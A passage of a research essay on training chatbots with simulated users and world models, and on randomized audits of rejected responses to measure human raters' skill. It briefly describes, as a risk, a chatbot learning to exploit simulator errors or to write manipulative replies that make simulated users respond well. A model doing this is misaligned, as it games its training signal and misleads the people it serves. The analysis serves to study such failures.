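An early use of this idea in preference labelling dealt with ambiguous questions, such as one about "football", which can mean different sports. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that raters who read only the next reply prefer a complete answer that guesses the meaning over a question that would settle it. They simulated several users for each question, one for each answer that human annotators had accepted. When a candidate reply was a clarifying question,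 each simulated user answered it and the chatbot replied again. They then labelled as preferred the reply that led the most users to the answer they wanted, and chose the direct answer in a tie. Training on these labels improved F1 by 4–5% over training on standard preference labels. F1 combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea to longer conversations. For each candidate reply, they had GPT-4o-mini play the user for a few more turns, pursuing a goal the chatbot could not see. They scored each resulting conversation roughly as follows and averaged over the simulated futures:

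$$R = S - \min(\lambda T, 1) + J$$

S measures success at the task, T is the amount of text the user has to read and write, λ sets the penalty for that text, and J is another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. To make training pairs, the researchers ranked the candidate replies at each turn by this score and labelled them "chosen" and "rejected", so the labels came from the simulation instead of a preference rater.

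One of their examples shows why looking ahead can reverse a preference. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides code at once, but assumes the user wants common words removed. Reply B asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred A, while both replies scored zero on a test of correctness, because A's code was wrong and B had no code yet. When the researchers simulated two or three more turns, B scored far higher, because the answers to its questions led to code that passed every test.

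Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on such scores and report that the trained model beat the best alternative by an average of 18.5% on writing, coding and maths tasks. These gains are relative; in maths, for instance, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. GPT-4o-mini also simulated the user in those tests, so the study with real people is more informative. In that study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. About 57% of its users rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39% for the original.

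This is good evidence that simulated futures can help train an assistant that people like better. It is weaker evidence about any single pair of replies, because nobody checked whether the higher-scoring reply would have led to the better conversation with a real person. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance of benefit and cost. That is long enough to find out what a programmer wants, but too short to show later consequences, such as how a cat behaves in its second week.

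*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator for recommendation systems that takes one person's history and predicts, without simulating a conversation, how that person would respond to each of several candidate items. These predictions allow alternatives to be compared for the same person at the same moment, which real logs do not. The paper reports that a small model trained on them matched or beat much larger ones at recommendation. However, the simulator predicts engagement, which is closer to a thumbs-up than to a consequence. For example, a person can enjoy a video about feeding pets together even if their own pets later fight when fed that way.

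### The same recipe with a more realistic user

CollabLLM's simulated user was a general-purpose language model instructed to act like a person. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same method and judges, changing only the user simulator. One simulator was a typical role-playing model. Another was the same model further trained on people's messages from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations.

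In one study, 283 people did the same three kinds of writing as in CollabLLM's study and compared two assistants side by side at every turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is not a detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time.

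Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score from the judges from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the trained assistant scored only 72.9, so much of what it had learned seems to have been specific to the role-playing simulator. That was still 12 points above the untrained assistant's score with the fine-tuned simulator, yet human participants had no preference between the two assistants. The judges may have been wrong as well as the simulated users, or the assistant may have improved at something other than the writing tasks that people tried.

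Suh and colleagues' setup differed too much from CollabLLM's for their result to count as a failed replication. They used a smaller assistant, rewarded whole conversations on the judges' scores alone, and did not sample separate continuations for each reply. But their result shows that training with a plausible simulated user can produce large gains in simulation and none with people. In automated tests, larger fine-tuned simulators produced significantly better assistants, but larger role-playing models did not.

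### How closely simulated users resemble people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of simulated users with people. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models acting as users worked with the same AI agent on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of how closely users' behaviour, results and ratings resembled those of people, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

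The simulated customers were too easy to serve. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, it was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and wrote short messages in 1%, compared with 29%. In a small test, telling the simulator about these differences brought some of its behaviors closer to people's, but the overall index worsened from 70.9 to 64.6.

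Simulators can rank responses wrongly because their errors vary. If they overrated every response by the same amount, the ranking would still be correct. In *Lost in Simulation*, a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate at representing speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the language model used to simulate the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

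In both studies, the human participants were working through assigned tasks. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied customers with their own money at stake. The data were 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents on a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. In a sample of 374, Chen stopped each conversation at up to three points, had a language model write the parent's next message, and compared it with the real one. Another model graded both messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

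The simulated messages closely matched those of parents who went on to pay, with an error of 0.09 steps toward buying. For parents who did not pay, the error was 0.40 steps. These parents resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but in only 13.5% of their simulated ones. For example, where real parents wrote things like "Busy", the simulated parents asked about the price.

The error also depended on what the agent had just said, which matters more for comparing responses. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real parents and 75.2% of simulated ones seemed to be considering the purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. The simulator thus overstated the share by about 30 points after a pitch and about 1 point after a question. The six kinds of message still ranked the same for simulated parents as for real ones in Chen's data. But the same error would reverse any comparison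 in which a neutral question was really ahead of a pitch by less than about 29 points. The evidence is also limited because Chen worked alone, used data from a single service, relied on a language model for grading, and simulated only one message at a time.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) presents a more optimistic view, that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants. These findings may be compatible. A developer ranking two assistants can average over hundreds of conversations, which cancels some of the simulator's errors, but a rater who wants to know what one rejected response would have done can't rely on that averaging.

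It is also unclear which kind of simulator to trust. Fine-tuning on real conversations helped Suh and colleagues, but Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8B, a simulator built in much the same way, scored only 62.0 on their index. It sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. They attribute this to its limited ability to follow complicated instructions. A simulator that is realistic in open-ended chat may therefore be a poor choice for airline bookings, so it has to be tested separately on each kind of task.

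### Errors in a simulator that never receives the reply

Liang and colleagues keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so whatever errors the model makes, "the AI has no incentive to distort them". But the world model must still know what the person did, and it can be more wrong about some actions than others. Let T be the true success rate of each piece of advice, and e the simulator's error. The simulated difference between advice A and advice B is:

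$$S_A - S_B = (T_A - T_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

If the world model makes every animal slightly too placid, it might overestimate both success rates by 10 points. The errors cancel in the comparison, so the ranking is still correct. But if the model reproduces a popular belief that animals bond over food, the errors could differ. Say it predicts that separate rooms work 75% of the time when they actually work 70%, and that shared meals work 85% of the time when they actually work 50%. The worse advice then looks ten points better. The rater would see this wrong ranking in nearly every large batch of runs, and would become more confident in it as the runs added up.

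Running the simulation with other seeds wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every run uses the same world model. A different language model might make the same mistake if it was trained on similar text. The chatbot isn't an independent check either, especially if the same model simulates the world. Liang and colleagues got good results even when the chatbot's own small model ran the simulation, but the facts about their simulated shop came from a list.

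Training can also exploit simulator errors that the chatbot cannot cause. Suppose ten pieces of advice each work 60% of the time, and the simulator's estimates of those rates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the advice with the highest estimate will appear to work about 75% of the time. Reinforcement learning would push the chatbot towards that advice, though it is no better than the other nine. The chatbot therefore has an incentive to recommend whatever the simulator overrates, even though it has no incentive to distort the simulation.

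Another error can hide a real difference between responses. To simulate a particular kind of user, developers sometimes train the simulator on old conversations that they have labelled by outcome, such as "ended in a purchase". *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one recommendation succeeds 80% of the time and another 20%, and the old chatbot made each of them half the time. The simulator learns that half of all conversations end in a purchase. It still produces a 50% success rate when it plays the user for a chatbot that always makes the better recommendation, so a rater comparing the two branches would see a tie.

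The remedy is to describe the simulated person only by traits they had before the conversation, which is why the procedure above begins with those traits. For example, the description can include "has little patience" but not "ends up frustrated", because the old chatbot may have caused the frustration. Tennenholtz and colleagues also allow moods that change during the conversation, as long as the simulator derives them only from what has already happened.

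### When the wording is what matters

Hiding the reply from the world model works when the person's decision captures everything important about the reply. "Bought option A" is nearly enough for a shopper, but "kept the animals in separate rooms" leaves out a lot for the pet owner. Suppose two replies both recommend separate rooms, but only the first explains that growling on the third day is normal. An owner who read the second might panic and give up. If the world model receives only the words "separate rooms", it will predict the same range of outcomes for both replies, however many times it runs.

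A simulator needs the text of a reply to simulate the effects of its clarity, its encouragement, and any warnings a reader might skip. It also needs the text when a reply affects the reader without any decision in between, as when someone wants comfort after a death or an explanation of long division.

Letting a user simulator read the replies brings the incentive back, because a chatbot can learn to write whatever makes simulated users behave well. The assistant trained against a role-player in Suh and colleagues' experiment may have done this. In Chen's results, sales pitches worked far better on simulated parents than on real ones, which suggests that such a chatbot might learn to write sales pitches.

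Developers could limit the damage by showing the reply only to the user simulator, which would produce a record of concrete actions, such as "opened the door on day three". The world model would receive only that record. A manipulative reply could still mislead the simulated owner about what to do, as it might mislead a real one, but it couldn't directly change how the simulated cat reacts. The result would then depend on whether the simulated owner opens the door as often as a real owner would.

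### Consequences that someone can check

In some tasks the outcome is real even though parts of the conversation are not.

| Task | What decides the outcome | What the simulator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Two finished functions | Running both on the same tests | Nothing |
| An ambiguous question (Zhang and colleagues) | Answers that people had accepted | The user's reply to a clarifying question |
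| Help with code over several turns (Wu and colleagues) | Tests on the final code | All the user's messages |
| Introducing a cat to a dog | The world model's prediction | The owner, both animals and the result |

In the middle rows, a simulated user can steer the conversation somewhere a real user wouldn't, but it can't make broken code pass a test. In the last row, nothing outside the simulation can correct the simulated user's errors.

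The realism of the simulated user seems to matter less when a task has a right answer. Suh and colleagues compared assistants trained with their two main simulators on tasks from real conversations. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, at about 13 percentage points on a checklist of what a good reply should contain. There was no significant difference in maths or coding.

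A check can also measure the wrong thing. The customer-service tasks that Zhou and colleagues used come with an automatic test of whether the database ended in the right state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this test to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement may reflect known faults in the tasks, and customers can be wrong about whether their flight has been changed. But a rater who learned from this test would learn to predict database entries, which are only part of what the customer wanted.

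### What a rater would learn from simulated outcomes

None of these studies trained human raters on simulated outcomes and then tested them on real ones, but simple arithmetic shows the risk. Take pairs in which exactly one response would work in reality, and suppose the simulator identifies it 75% of the time. A rater practises until they agree with the simulator in 80% of these pairs, and learns to state 80% confidence. By the simulator's results, the rater is perfectly calibrated. If the rater's disagreements with the simulator are unrelated to its mistakes, the rater's real accuracy is:

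$$0.80 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.65$$

The rater is overconfident by 15 percentage points. With more practice, they might come to agree with the simulator every time and claim to be certain. Their real accuracy would rise to 75%, but their overconfidence would grow to 25 points. Practice would improve the judgement of a rater who started out less accurate than the simulator, but it would also make them less aware of their mistakes. A rater who was already right 80% of the time would become less accurate by learning to match the simulator.

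Somebody has to compare the simulator with reality to find out how far to trust it. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the ranking holds. A rater with selective feedback already has some of the data for such a check. If the simulator gives the chosen response an 80% chance of success in each of 100 cases, about 80 of those responses should work. If only 60 do, the rater should discount the simulator's predictions.

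A simulator that passes that check could still be wrong about the rejected responses. Chen's simulator was almost exactly right about the parents who bought and badly wrong about those who didn't, so a test on buyers alone would have missed the problem. Similarly, a simulator could perfectly predict what happens with separate rooms and still be wrong about shared meals. Testing its predictions about rejected responses requires real outcomes, and somebody would have to put some of those responses into use to collect them.

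## What would randomized audits of rejected responses show, and what would they cost?

Two kinds of random audit could show the real outcomes of rejected responses. In a parallel audit, somebody tries both responses from a randomly selected pair and records both outcomes. In a substitution audit, somebody uses the rejected response instead of the chosen one in a small random share of cases. A programmer comparing two functions could run either audit, but the pet owner could run only a substitution audit because the first fortnight happens only once.

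In both designs, the random draw should come after the rater has chosen. Raters who knew beforehand which pairs would be audited might read those pairs more carefully, and the audit would then overstate how well they usually choose.

### Carrying out both responses

Take a rater with a base rate of 0.80 and a discrimination of 0.75. If outcomes within pairs are independent, 100 parallel audits would on average give these counts:

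| | Rejected response works | Rejected response fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response works | 64 | 24 |
| Chosen response fails | 8 | 4 |

Selective feedback gives the rater only the row totals, 88 successes and 12 failures. A parallel audit adds the outcomes of the rejected responses, which fill in the table's four cells. Exactly one response worked in 32 pairs, and the rater had picked it in 24 of them, so q is 24/32 = 0.75. We can calculate this without knowing the base rate, p, or assuming that the two outcomes are independent. The same table also gives p and the correlation between the outcomes.

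Parallel audits take the least effort when a computer can produce the outcome. A programmer can run both functions in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can't damage anything outside. If each run takes a second, there is no reason to audit only a sample of pairs. Sampling becomes useful when outcomes take more effort to obtain, for example when an expert needs an hour to check each result.

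The design fails when carrying out one response changes the outcome of the other, as happens with most advice to people. A teacher could give a child two explanations of long division, but the second would benefit from whatever the child learned from the first.

### Using the rejected response now and then

A substitution audit never reveals both outcomes for the same pair. It gives two success rates from different pairs, s for chosen responses and r for rejected ones. If outcomes within pairs are independent, these rates satisfy two equations:

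$$s + r = 2p \qquad\qquad s - r = 2p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

For the same rater, chosen responses succeed 88% of the time and rejected ones 72%. These rates add up to 1.60, and p is half of that, or 0.80. They differ by 0.16, and dividing that by 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 gives 0.50 for 2q − 1, so q is 0.75. Without the audit, the rater sees only the 88% success rate, s, which many combinations of p and q could produce.

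Only the first equation holds regardless of how the outcomes are correlated. Success rates of 88% and 72% could come from a rater with a discrimination of 1.00 if the correlation is 0.5, or 0.70 if the outcomes are as negatively correlated as they can be. A substitution audit therefore shows how much the rater's choices improve on a coin toss, here by 8 percentage points, but leaves some doubt about the rater's discrimination, q.

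A more serious problem arises when the rater is also the person who follows the advice. In an earlier example, a rater who guesses sees 80% success because extra effort rescues half of the responses that would otherwise fail. Suppose that rater makes no such effort with substituted responses, and 60% of them work. The equations then give a base rate of 0.70 and a discrimination of 0.74, although the rater has no skill. A company could avoid this by having raters choose responses for other people, who wouldn't know which response the rater had preferred, but this wouldn't help the pet owner, who knows which advice they wanted to follow.

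### How many audits it takes

Statisticians usually plan a test to have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A false alarm here means concluding that a rater who is guessing does better or worse than chance. By that standard, distinguishing a discrimination of 0.75 from guessing takes about 29 pairs with differing outcomes. Only 32% of pairs have differing outcomes when p is 0.80, so the rater needs about 91 parallel audits.

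A substitution audit needs only about 64 rejected responses because it compares their outcomes with those of about 1,200 chosen responses, which are collected anyway. If 5% of choices are audited, it takes about 1,270 choices to collect 64 substitutions. Each substitution lowers the chance of success by 16 percentage points, so users experience about 10 extra failures in total.

The numbers grow quickly when the rater is less skilled or the model is better:

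| p | q | Parallel audits | Substitutions | Choices at a 5% audit rate | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 91 | 64 | 1,270 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 161 | 123 | 2,460 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 606 | 356 | 7,110 | 23 |

(These are approximations, and they assume independent outcomes within pairs. A less cautious version of the substitution test would need only about 44 substitutions in the first row.)

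Auditing more often gives a faster answer with little increase in failures for users. With an audit rate of 20% instead of 5%, the rater in the first row needs only about 350 choices, and the number of extra failures rises from 10 to 11. That number also depends on the rater's skill. Replacing a guesser's choices with the rejected responses causes no extra failures on average, and doing the same for a rater who does worse than chance reduces failures.

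For a single rater, parallel audits of code are practical. A programmer who compares ten pairs of functions a day would have 91 results in two weeks, though a programmer with a discrimination of 0.60 would need about three months. Even then, the estimate would be rough. If the programmer picked the working function in 22 of 29 informative pairs, the 95% confidence interval for q would run from about 0.58 to 0.88. The pet owner, who asks 100 questions a year, would need almost 13 years of substitution audits at a 5% rate.

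A pool of raters can get an answer much sooner. A hundred pet owners could make 1,270 choices between them in less than two months. They would learn the group's average discrimination, which might be enough for a developer deciding whether to train on raters' choices about pet advice. No owner would learn whether they are better or worse than the rest.

A few audits of one rater can still move the estimate for that rater slightly away from the pool's average. Suppose earlier audits suggest that raters' accuracy averages 0.65 and that nearly all of them fall between 0.55 and 0.75. A new rater then picks the better response in 8 of 10 informative pairs. The best estimate of this rater's accuracy is about 0.67, because luck explains most of the difference between 8 out of 10 and the average.

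### Why raters shouldn't choose what to audit

Raters could instead request audits when they feel they need them, which might seem more efficient. *Confidence Regulates Feedback Processing During Human Probabilistic Learning* (Ben Yehuda, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that suggests who would ask. Twenty-five people learned which of two mouse buttons went with each of two pictures, starting again with new pictures every 16 trials. They earned three points for a right answer and lost three for a wrong one. In half of the blocks, after rating their confidence, they could give up two points for feedback, which was misleading a quarter of the time.

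People whose confidence levelled off later also kept paying for feedback for longer (β = 0.52, where 0 would mean no relationship). Once confidence was accounted for, the point at which accuracy levelled off made almost no difference (β = 0.02). After people stopped paying, they bought feedback again on only 3% of trials.

On average, these participants kept paying after they had stopped improving, because their accuracy levelled off before their confidence did. Ben Yehuda and colleagues regard the habit as a sensible way to save effort. The study was small, and the difference between confidence and accuracy as predictors only just passed a one-sided significance test (P = 0.042). In another experiment, 59 people could buy feedback while learning for a memory test, and Neuroscience News' *Low Confidence Drives Feedback-Seeking, Boosts Learning Outcomes* reports that low confidence drove them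 to seek it.

Requesting feedback only on doubtful answers works badly for a rater who is sure and wrong, like the most confident people without feedback in the Czech study of AI-generated texts by Milička and colleagues. If those people could have requested feedback, they would probably have asked about the answers they doubted and not checked their worst mistakes.

Requested audits would also give the wrong estimate of q for more ordinary raters. Suppose a rater is confident about half of the informative pairs and gets 80% of those right, but only 55% of the rest. The rater's true discrimination is 67.5%, but auditing only the doubtful pairs would give an estimate of 55%. Random selection avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on what the rater thinks.

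Theorists study a version of this problem called apple tasting. An inspector sorting apples can find out whether one is bad only by biting into it. Formally, a learner predicts 0 or 1 for each item in a series and gets feedback only after predicting 1. A spam filter is a common example, according to *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024). The user sees any junk the filter lets through, which can provide feedback, but may not notice a message it wrongly blocks.

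*Apple Tasting* (2023) calls a set of possible rules learnable if some algorithm's extra mistakes, compared with the best rule in the set, shrink toward zero as a share of the rounds. Such an algorithm must sometimes taste an apple it expects to be bad. Earlier algorithms nearly always made random choices, but *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that any set of rules learnable in the easiest standard setting can also be learnt under apple tasting without random choices. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) considers learners that also pick which item to judge next, as a rater might pick easy pairs first. These learners also get no feedback after predicting 0.

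A well-designed audit schedule could replace random selection if the only aim were to help raters learn. But random selection also helps with measurement, because it makes the audited pairs comparable with the others without anyone having to know what makes a pair difficult.

### Random loans and late admissions

Lenders have run audits much like these. Monedo, a financial technology company, made small loans in Spain and normally used a scoring model to help decide which applicants to approve. It also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would usually have rejected. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that 66% of these loans went bad, meaning the borrower missed payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the normal way.

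The random sample covered all kinds of applicants, so its 66% failure rate is an estimate for all applicants, not just the rejected ones. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If that also held for this period, the failure rate among rejected applicants would be between 73% and 84%. The company's selection was evidently much better than chance. Finding this out was expensive, since the random loans produced about 530 more bad debts than the same number of ordinary loans would have.

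The sample also allowed Kozodoi and colleagues to test nine ways of correcting a scoring model for the missing outcomes. On average across four measures, five of them did worse than ignoring rejected applicants. The worst labeled every rejected applicant as bad, which reduced the chance that the model would rank a random good applicant above a random bad one from 80% to 67%. The researchers' own method did best, but raised that chance only from 80% to 82%. They warn that testing such corrections on accepted applicants alone gives misleading results, so without the random loans Monedo might have picked a correction that made its model worse.

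A South African lender audited a narrower group, some of the rejected applications that its loan officers considered marginal. Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Credit Access* (2008) describes how the officers first separated these from "egregiously uncreditworthy" applications. For some of the marginal ones, the officer's computer then showed a randomly selected message to approve the loan or keep the rejection. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa* reports a sample of 787 applicants.

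The extra loans seem to have been profitable, but much less so than the lender's normal loans. The officers had therefore ranked applicants sensibly but been too strict, as the senior managers who agreed to the experiment had suspected. A chatbot user who presses thumbs-down on adequate answers may also be too strict. Karlan and Zinman also studied a lender in Manila that accepted some marginal applicants at random.

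The officers in South Africa had a financial incentive to avoid risk, and they followed the message to approve only 53% of the time, even though their managers had told them to always follow it. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone who got one message with everyone who got the other, whether or not a loan followed. This keeps the comparison fair but makes the measured difference smaller. A substitution audit could have the same problem, since a pet owner randomly assigned the shared meals may be tempted to refuse them. If people carried out only 53% of substitutions, the audit would need more than three times as many to reach the same certainty as with full compliance.

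The best-known case in admissions came in 1979, when the Texas legislature made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more applicants late in the season, all of whom the school had interviewed and rejected. *Belief in the unstructured interview* reports that by the end of medical training and one further year, these students did not differ meaningfully from those first accepted in academic performance, clinical performance, or dropout rate.

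In the terms used here, s and r were about equal, so the school's choice between these groups had added little or nothing. But the school didn't draw the 50 at random. It may have taken the strongest rejected applicants, and some of the others had probably accepted places elsewhere. With only 50 people in the group, the study would also probably have missed a modest difference, such as success rates of 90% in the first group and 80% in the second.

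None of these cases involved AI responses. The nearest common practice in software is the A/B test, in which a company randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product and compares the results to see which version does better on average. The test measures a rater's judgement only if the company also records which response the rater preferred in each case.

### Responses that nobody should receive

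A substitution audit deliberately gives some people a response that a rater thought was worse. For most questions, the risk to each user is small. At a 5% audit rate, overall success for the rater with a discrimination of 0.75 would fall from 88% to 87.2%. But a dull recipe and a missed drug interaction count equally as failures in that average, and ten extra missed interactions would be unacceptable.

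Medical researchers usually accept assigning treatments at random when experts are unsure which is better. A substitution audit arguably meets this condition, because it tests whether the rater can identify the better response. This argument is reasonable for a rater with no record, but it weakens as results come in, because any evidence that the rater is skilled is also evidence that substitution harms users. A developer should therefore decide in advance when to stop the audit.

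Users also have a claim to be told about the audit, because a substituted response may leave them worse off. The South African lender did not tell applicants that part of its decision was random, but its experiment gave some people loans they would otherwise have been refused. A developer could tell users beforehand that a small share of answers will be the rater's second choice, without revealing which ones, and let them opt out. People who opt out may ask different kinds of questions, so the results would then apply only to those who stayed in.

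Responses that a reviewer considers dangerous have to stay out of the audit, even if the recipient consents to receiving them. But if the rater decides what counts as dangerous after choosing, a rater who dislikes audits can avoid them by calling every rejected response dangerous. It would be safer for someone else to check both responses before the rater sees them, and to leave out the pair if either fails. The remaining pairs then give a fair comparison between chosen and rejected responses.

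Audits can't show how often rejected responses would work in the pairs that reviewers exclude. If reviewers exclude 10 of every 100 pairs, and rejected responses work 72% of the time in the other 90, the rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 65% to 75%. More audits would not narrow that range, because the excluded pairs would still be untested.

This is a small gap in the average, but it may contain the judgements that matter most. If reviewers wrongly believe that feeding a cat and a dog side by side is dangerous, no owner in the audit will be advised to do it, and reviewers will keep the belief, as they would under selective feedback. The South African lender had the same gap, because it never randomly approved applicants whom officers put in the egregious group.

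Parallel audits can cover some of the excluded responses. A programmer who suspects that a function deletes files can run it in a sandbox with disposable files. The alternatives are weaker for advice to people. Experts can review the excluded responses, or a simulator can predict their consequences, but neither the reviews nor the predictions can be checked against real outcomes.

### Whether to tell the raters

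A developer with audit results can keep them private and use them only to decide how much each rater's opinion should count. If several raters judge the same pair and make their mistakes independently, the most accurate way to combine their votes gives each rater this weight:

$$w = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero, one with a discrimination of 0.60 gets 0.41, and one with 0.75 gets 1.10. In a group with one rater at 0.75 and two at 0.60, the better rater outvotes the other two together. When exactly one response in a pair would work, the group is then right 75% of the time, compared with 72% under a simple majority vote.

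That gain is modest, and it requires knowing each rater's q fairly well. About a quarter of raters whose true discrimination is 0.65 would pick the better response in five or fewer of ten informative pairs. A developer who set weights or pay from those ten pairs would penalize many of them for bad luck. Pulling the weights towards the pool's average would be fairer but would reduce the gain. When only one person rates each pair, there are no votes to combine, but the developer can still give that person's choices less influence in training.

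Private weighting leaves the rater's skill and overconfidence unchanged. Sending raters the results might make them more skilled and less overconfident, as feedback after every pair seems to have done in the study by Milička and colleagues. A parallel audit gives the same full feedback, but less often. At a 5% audit rate, a rater who makes 1,000 comparisons would get 50 results, of which about 16 would show one response working and the other failing. The Czech participants got 17 results in one session, all about the same question.

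Raters would learn much less from individual results of a substitution audit. Suppose the rater with a base rate of 0.80 and a discrimination of 0.75 hears that a rejected response worked. There is an 89% chance that the chosen response would have worked too, though the rater might take the result as proof of a mistake. A summary of many audits, such as 88% success for chosen responses and 72% for rejected ones, would be more useful. Raters who believe the summary can correct their confidence, but it doesn't show them what to look for in the next pair.

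The two uses also interfere with each other, because weights based on earlier audits become outdated if feedback improves a rater's judgement. Raters may also learn to predict what the audit measures, such as whether code passes a particular set of tests, and neglect qualities the tests miss. A developer could reduce both problems by continuing to audit and occasionally changing the tests.

A developer who runs parallel audits could also test whether the feedback works by sending the results to only a random half of the raters. Later audits would show whether those raters had improved. If each rater also stated a probability of being right before every audit, the developer could compare how overconfident the two halves were. With a base rate of 0.80, detecting a rise in average discrimination from 0.65 to 0.75 would take about 1,020 later audits in each half, or roughly 20 per rater with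 50 raters in each. The real number would be somewhat higher because raters differ.

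## Can raters be misled even when they see both outcomes?

A parallel audit shows a rater how both responses turned out. Suppose the pet owner could watch both fortnights, one with separate rooms and one with shared meals. The owner might still pay more attention to whatever supported the original choice, or mistake a lucky result for good advice. The fortnight with separate rooms might look peaceful while the dog, shut in alone, barked all night and kept the neighbours awake. If developers train a chatbot on the results that raters see, the training may improve only those results.

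### Learning more from welcome news

Palminteri and colleagues studied how people learn from the outcomes of options they turned down. Twenty people each made 192 choices between two symbols, each of which would win or lose a point, and saw both results after every choice. Another 20 did the same task but saw only the result for the symbol they chose. In some pairs, one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%. In others, both won half the time, or the better symbol became the worse one halfway through.

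The researchers modelled the learning with this rule:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha(R - Q)$$

Q is the person's estimate of what a symbol pays, R is the result they have just seen, and α is again the learning rate, or how fast the estimate changes. The model allowed different rates for results that were better or worse than expected, and for chosen and rejected symbols. Someone who learned equally from all of these would have the same rate throughout.

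People who saw both results learned faster from good surprises than from bad ones about the symbol they had chosen (P = 0.002), and faster from bad surprises than from good ones about the symbol they had rejected (P < 0.001). General optimism can't explain this, because an optimist would also learn more from good surprises about the rejected symbol. The researchers' measure of the bias averaged 0.72 in the more biased half of the group, who moved their estimates about six times as far after surprises that supported their choice as after equally large surprises against it. It averaged 0.36 in the less biased half, who moved their estimates about twice as far.

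A bias of this size can hide a lot. Suppose two kinds of response both work 80% of the time. A rater always picks the first kind, sees both outcomes, and learns three times as fast from news that supports the choice. The rater's estimates will average about 92% for the first kind and 57% for the second. If the first kind worked only 40% of the time, the estimates would average 67% and 57%, so the rater would still prefer the worse kind. (A real person might try the second kind after a run of failures, and the bias would then start to favour that one.)

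In the experiment, the bias did little to worsen people's choices while the odds stayed the same. After the odds reversed, more biased people made worse choices than less biased people (P = 0.02 with both results shown). Seeing both results still seems to have helped overall, since the group that saw both chose better than the group that saw one (P = 0.05).

Habit is a rival explanation, because someone who tends to repeat their last choice regardless of the outcome can look like someone who ignores bad news. Palminteri and colleagues fitted a model with this tendency, and it explained the choices less well than a model with confirmation bias. A habit that builds up slowly over many choices might still explain part of the pattern.

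Later work connects confirmation bias to confidence. The 2022 review *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* reports similar asymmetries across different tasks and species, and argues that they make people too optimistic about choosing correctly. In *Linking confidence biases to reinforcement-learning processes*, Salem-Garcia and colleagues found that each person's estimated learning biases predicted their confidence biases. But people in Lebreton and colleagues' experiment were much less overconfident when they saw both outcomes, so confirmation bias doesn't cancel the benefit of full feedback.

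The bias could do more harm when raters have to interpret an outcome. It's clear whether a point was won, but an owner who expects separate rooms to work may interpret a growl as the dog settling in. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, a 2026 study that also covers mental effort, explains that if expectations only change what people feel, beliefs still move towards the truth, but more slowly. If people also learn less from experiences that contradict their expectations, their beliefs may never reach the truth.

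Some confirmation bias may even be useful. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* argues this for groups of simulated learners. But for an individual who rates one model after another, the poor performance after reversals seems more relevant.

### When sound advice ends badly

Someone with a spreading skin infection asks for advice. One response tells them to see a doctor that day and take any antibiotics prescribed. The other recommends honey and a week's patience. Suppose the first ends badly 4% of the time, for example because of a severe allergic reaction, and the second ends badly 10% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, 1,000 cases would on average look like this:

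| | Honey ends well | Honey ends badly |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor ends well | 864 | 96 |
| Doctor ends badly | 36 | 4 |

The two responses lead to different results in 132 cases, and the reckless one does better in 36 of those (27%). After ten cases with full feedback, the sound advice has only a 51% chance of being ahead. The chance of a tie is 35%, and the chance that the reckless advice is ahead is 14%.

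The next table shows how many cases a rater would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the same standard as the parallel audits.

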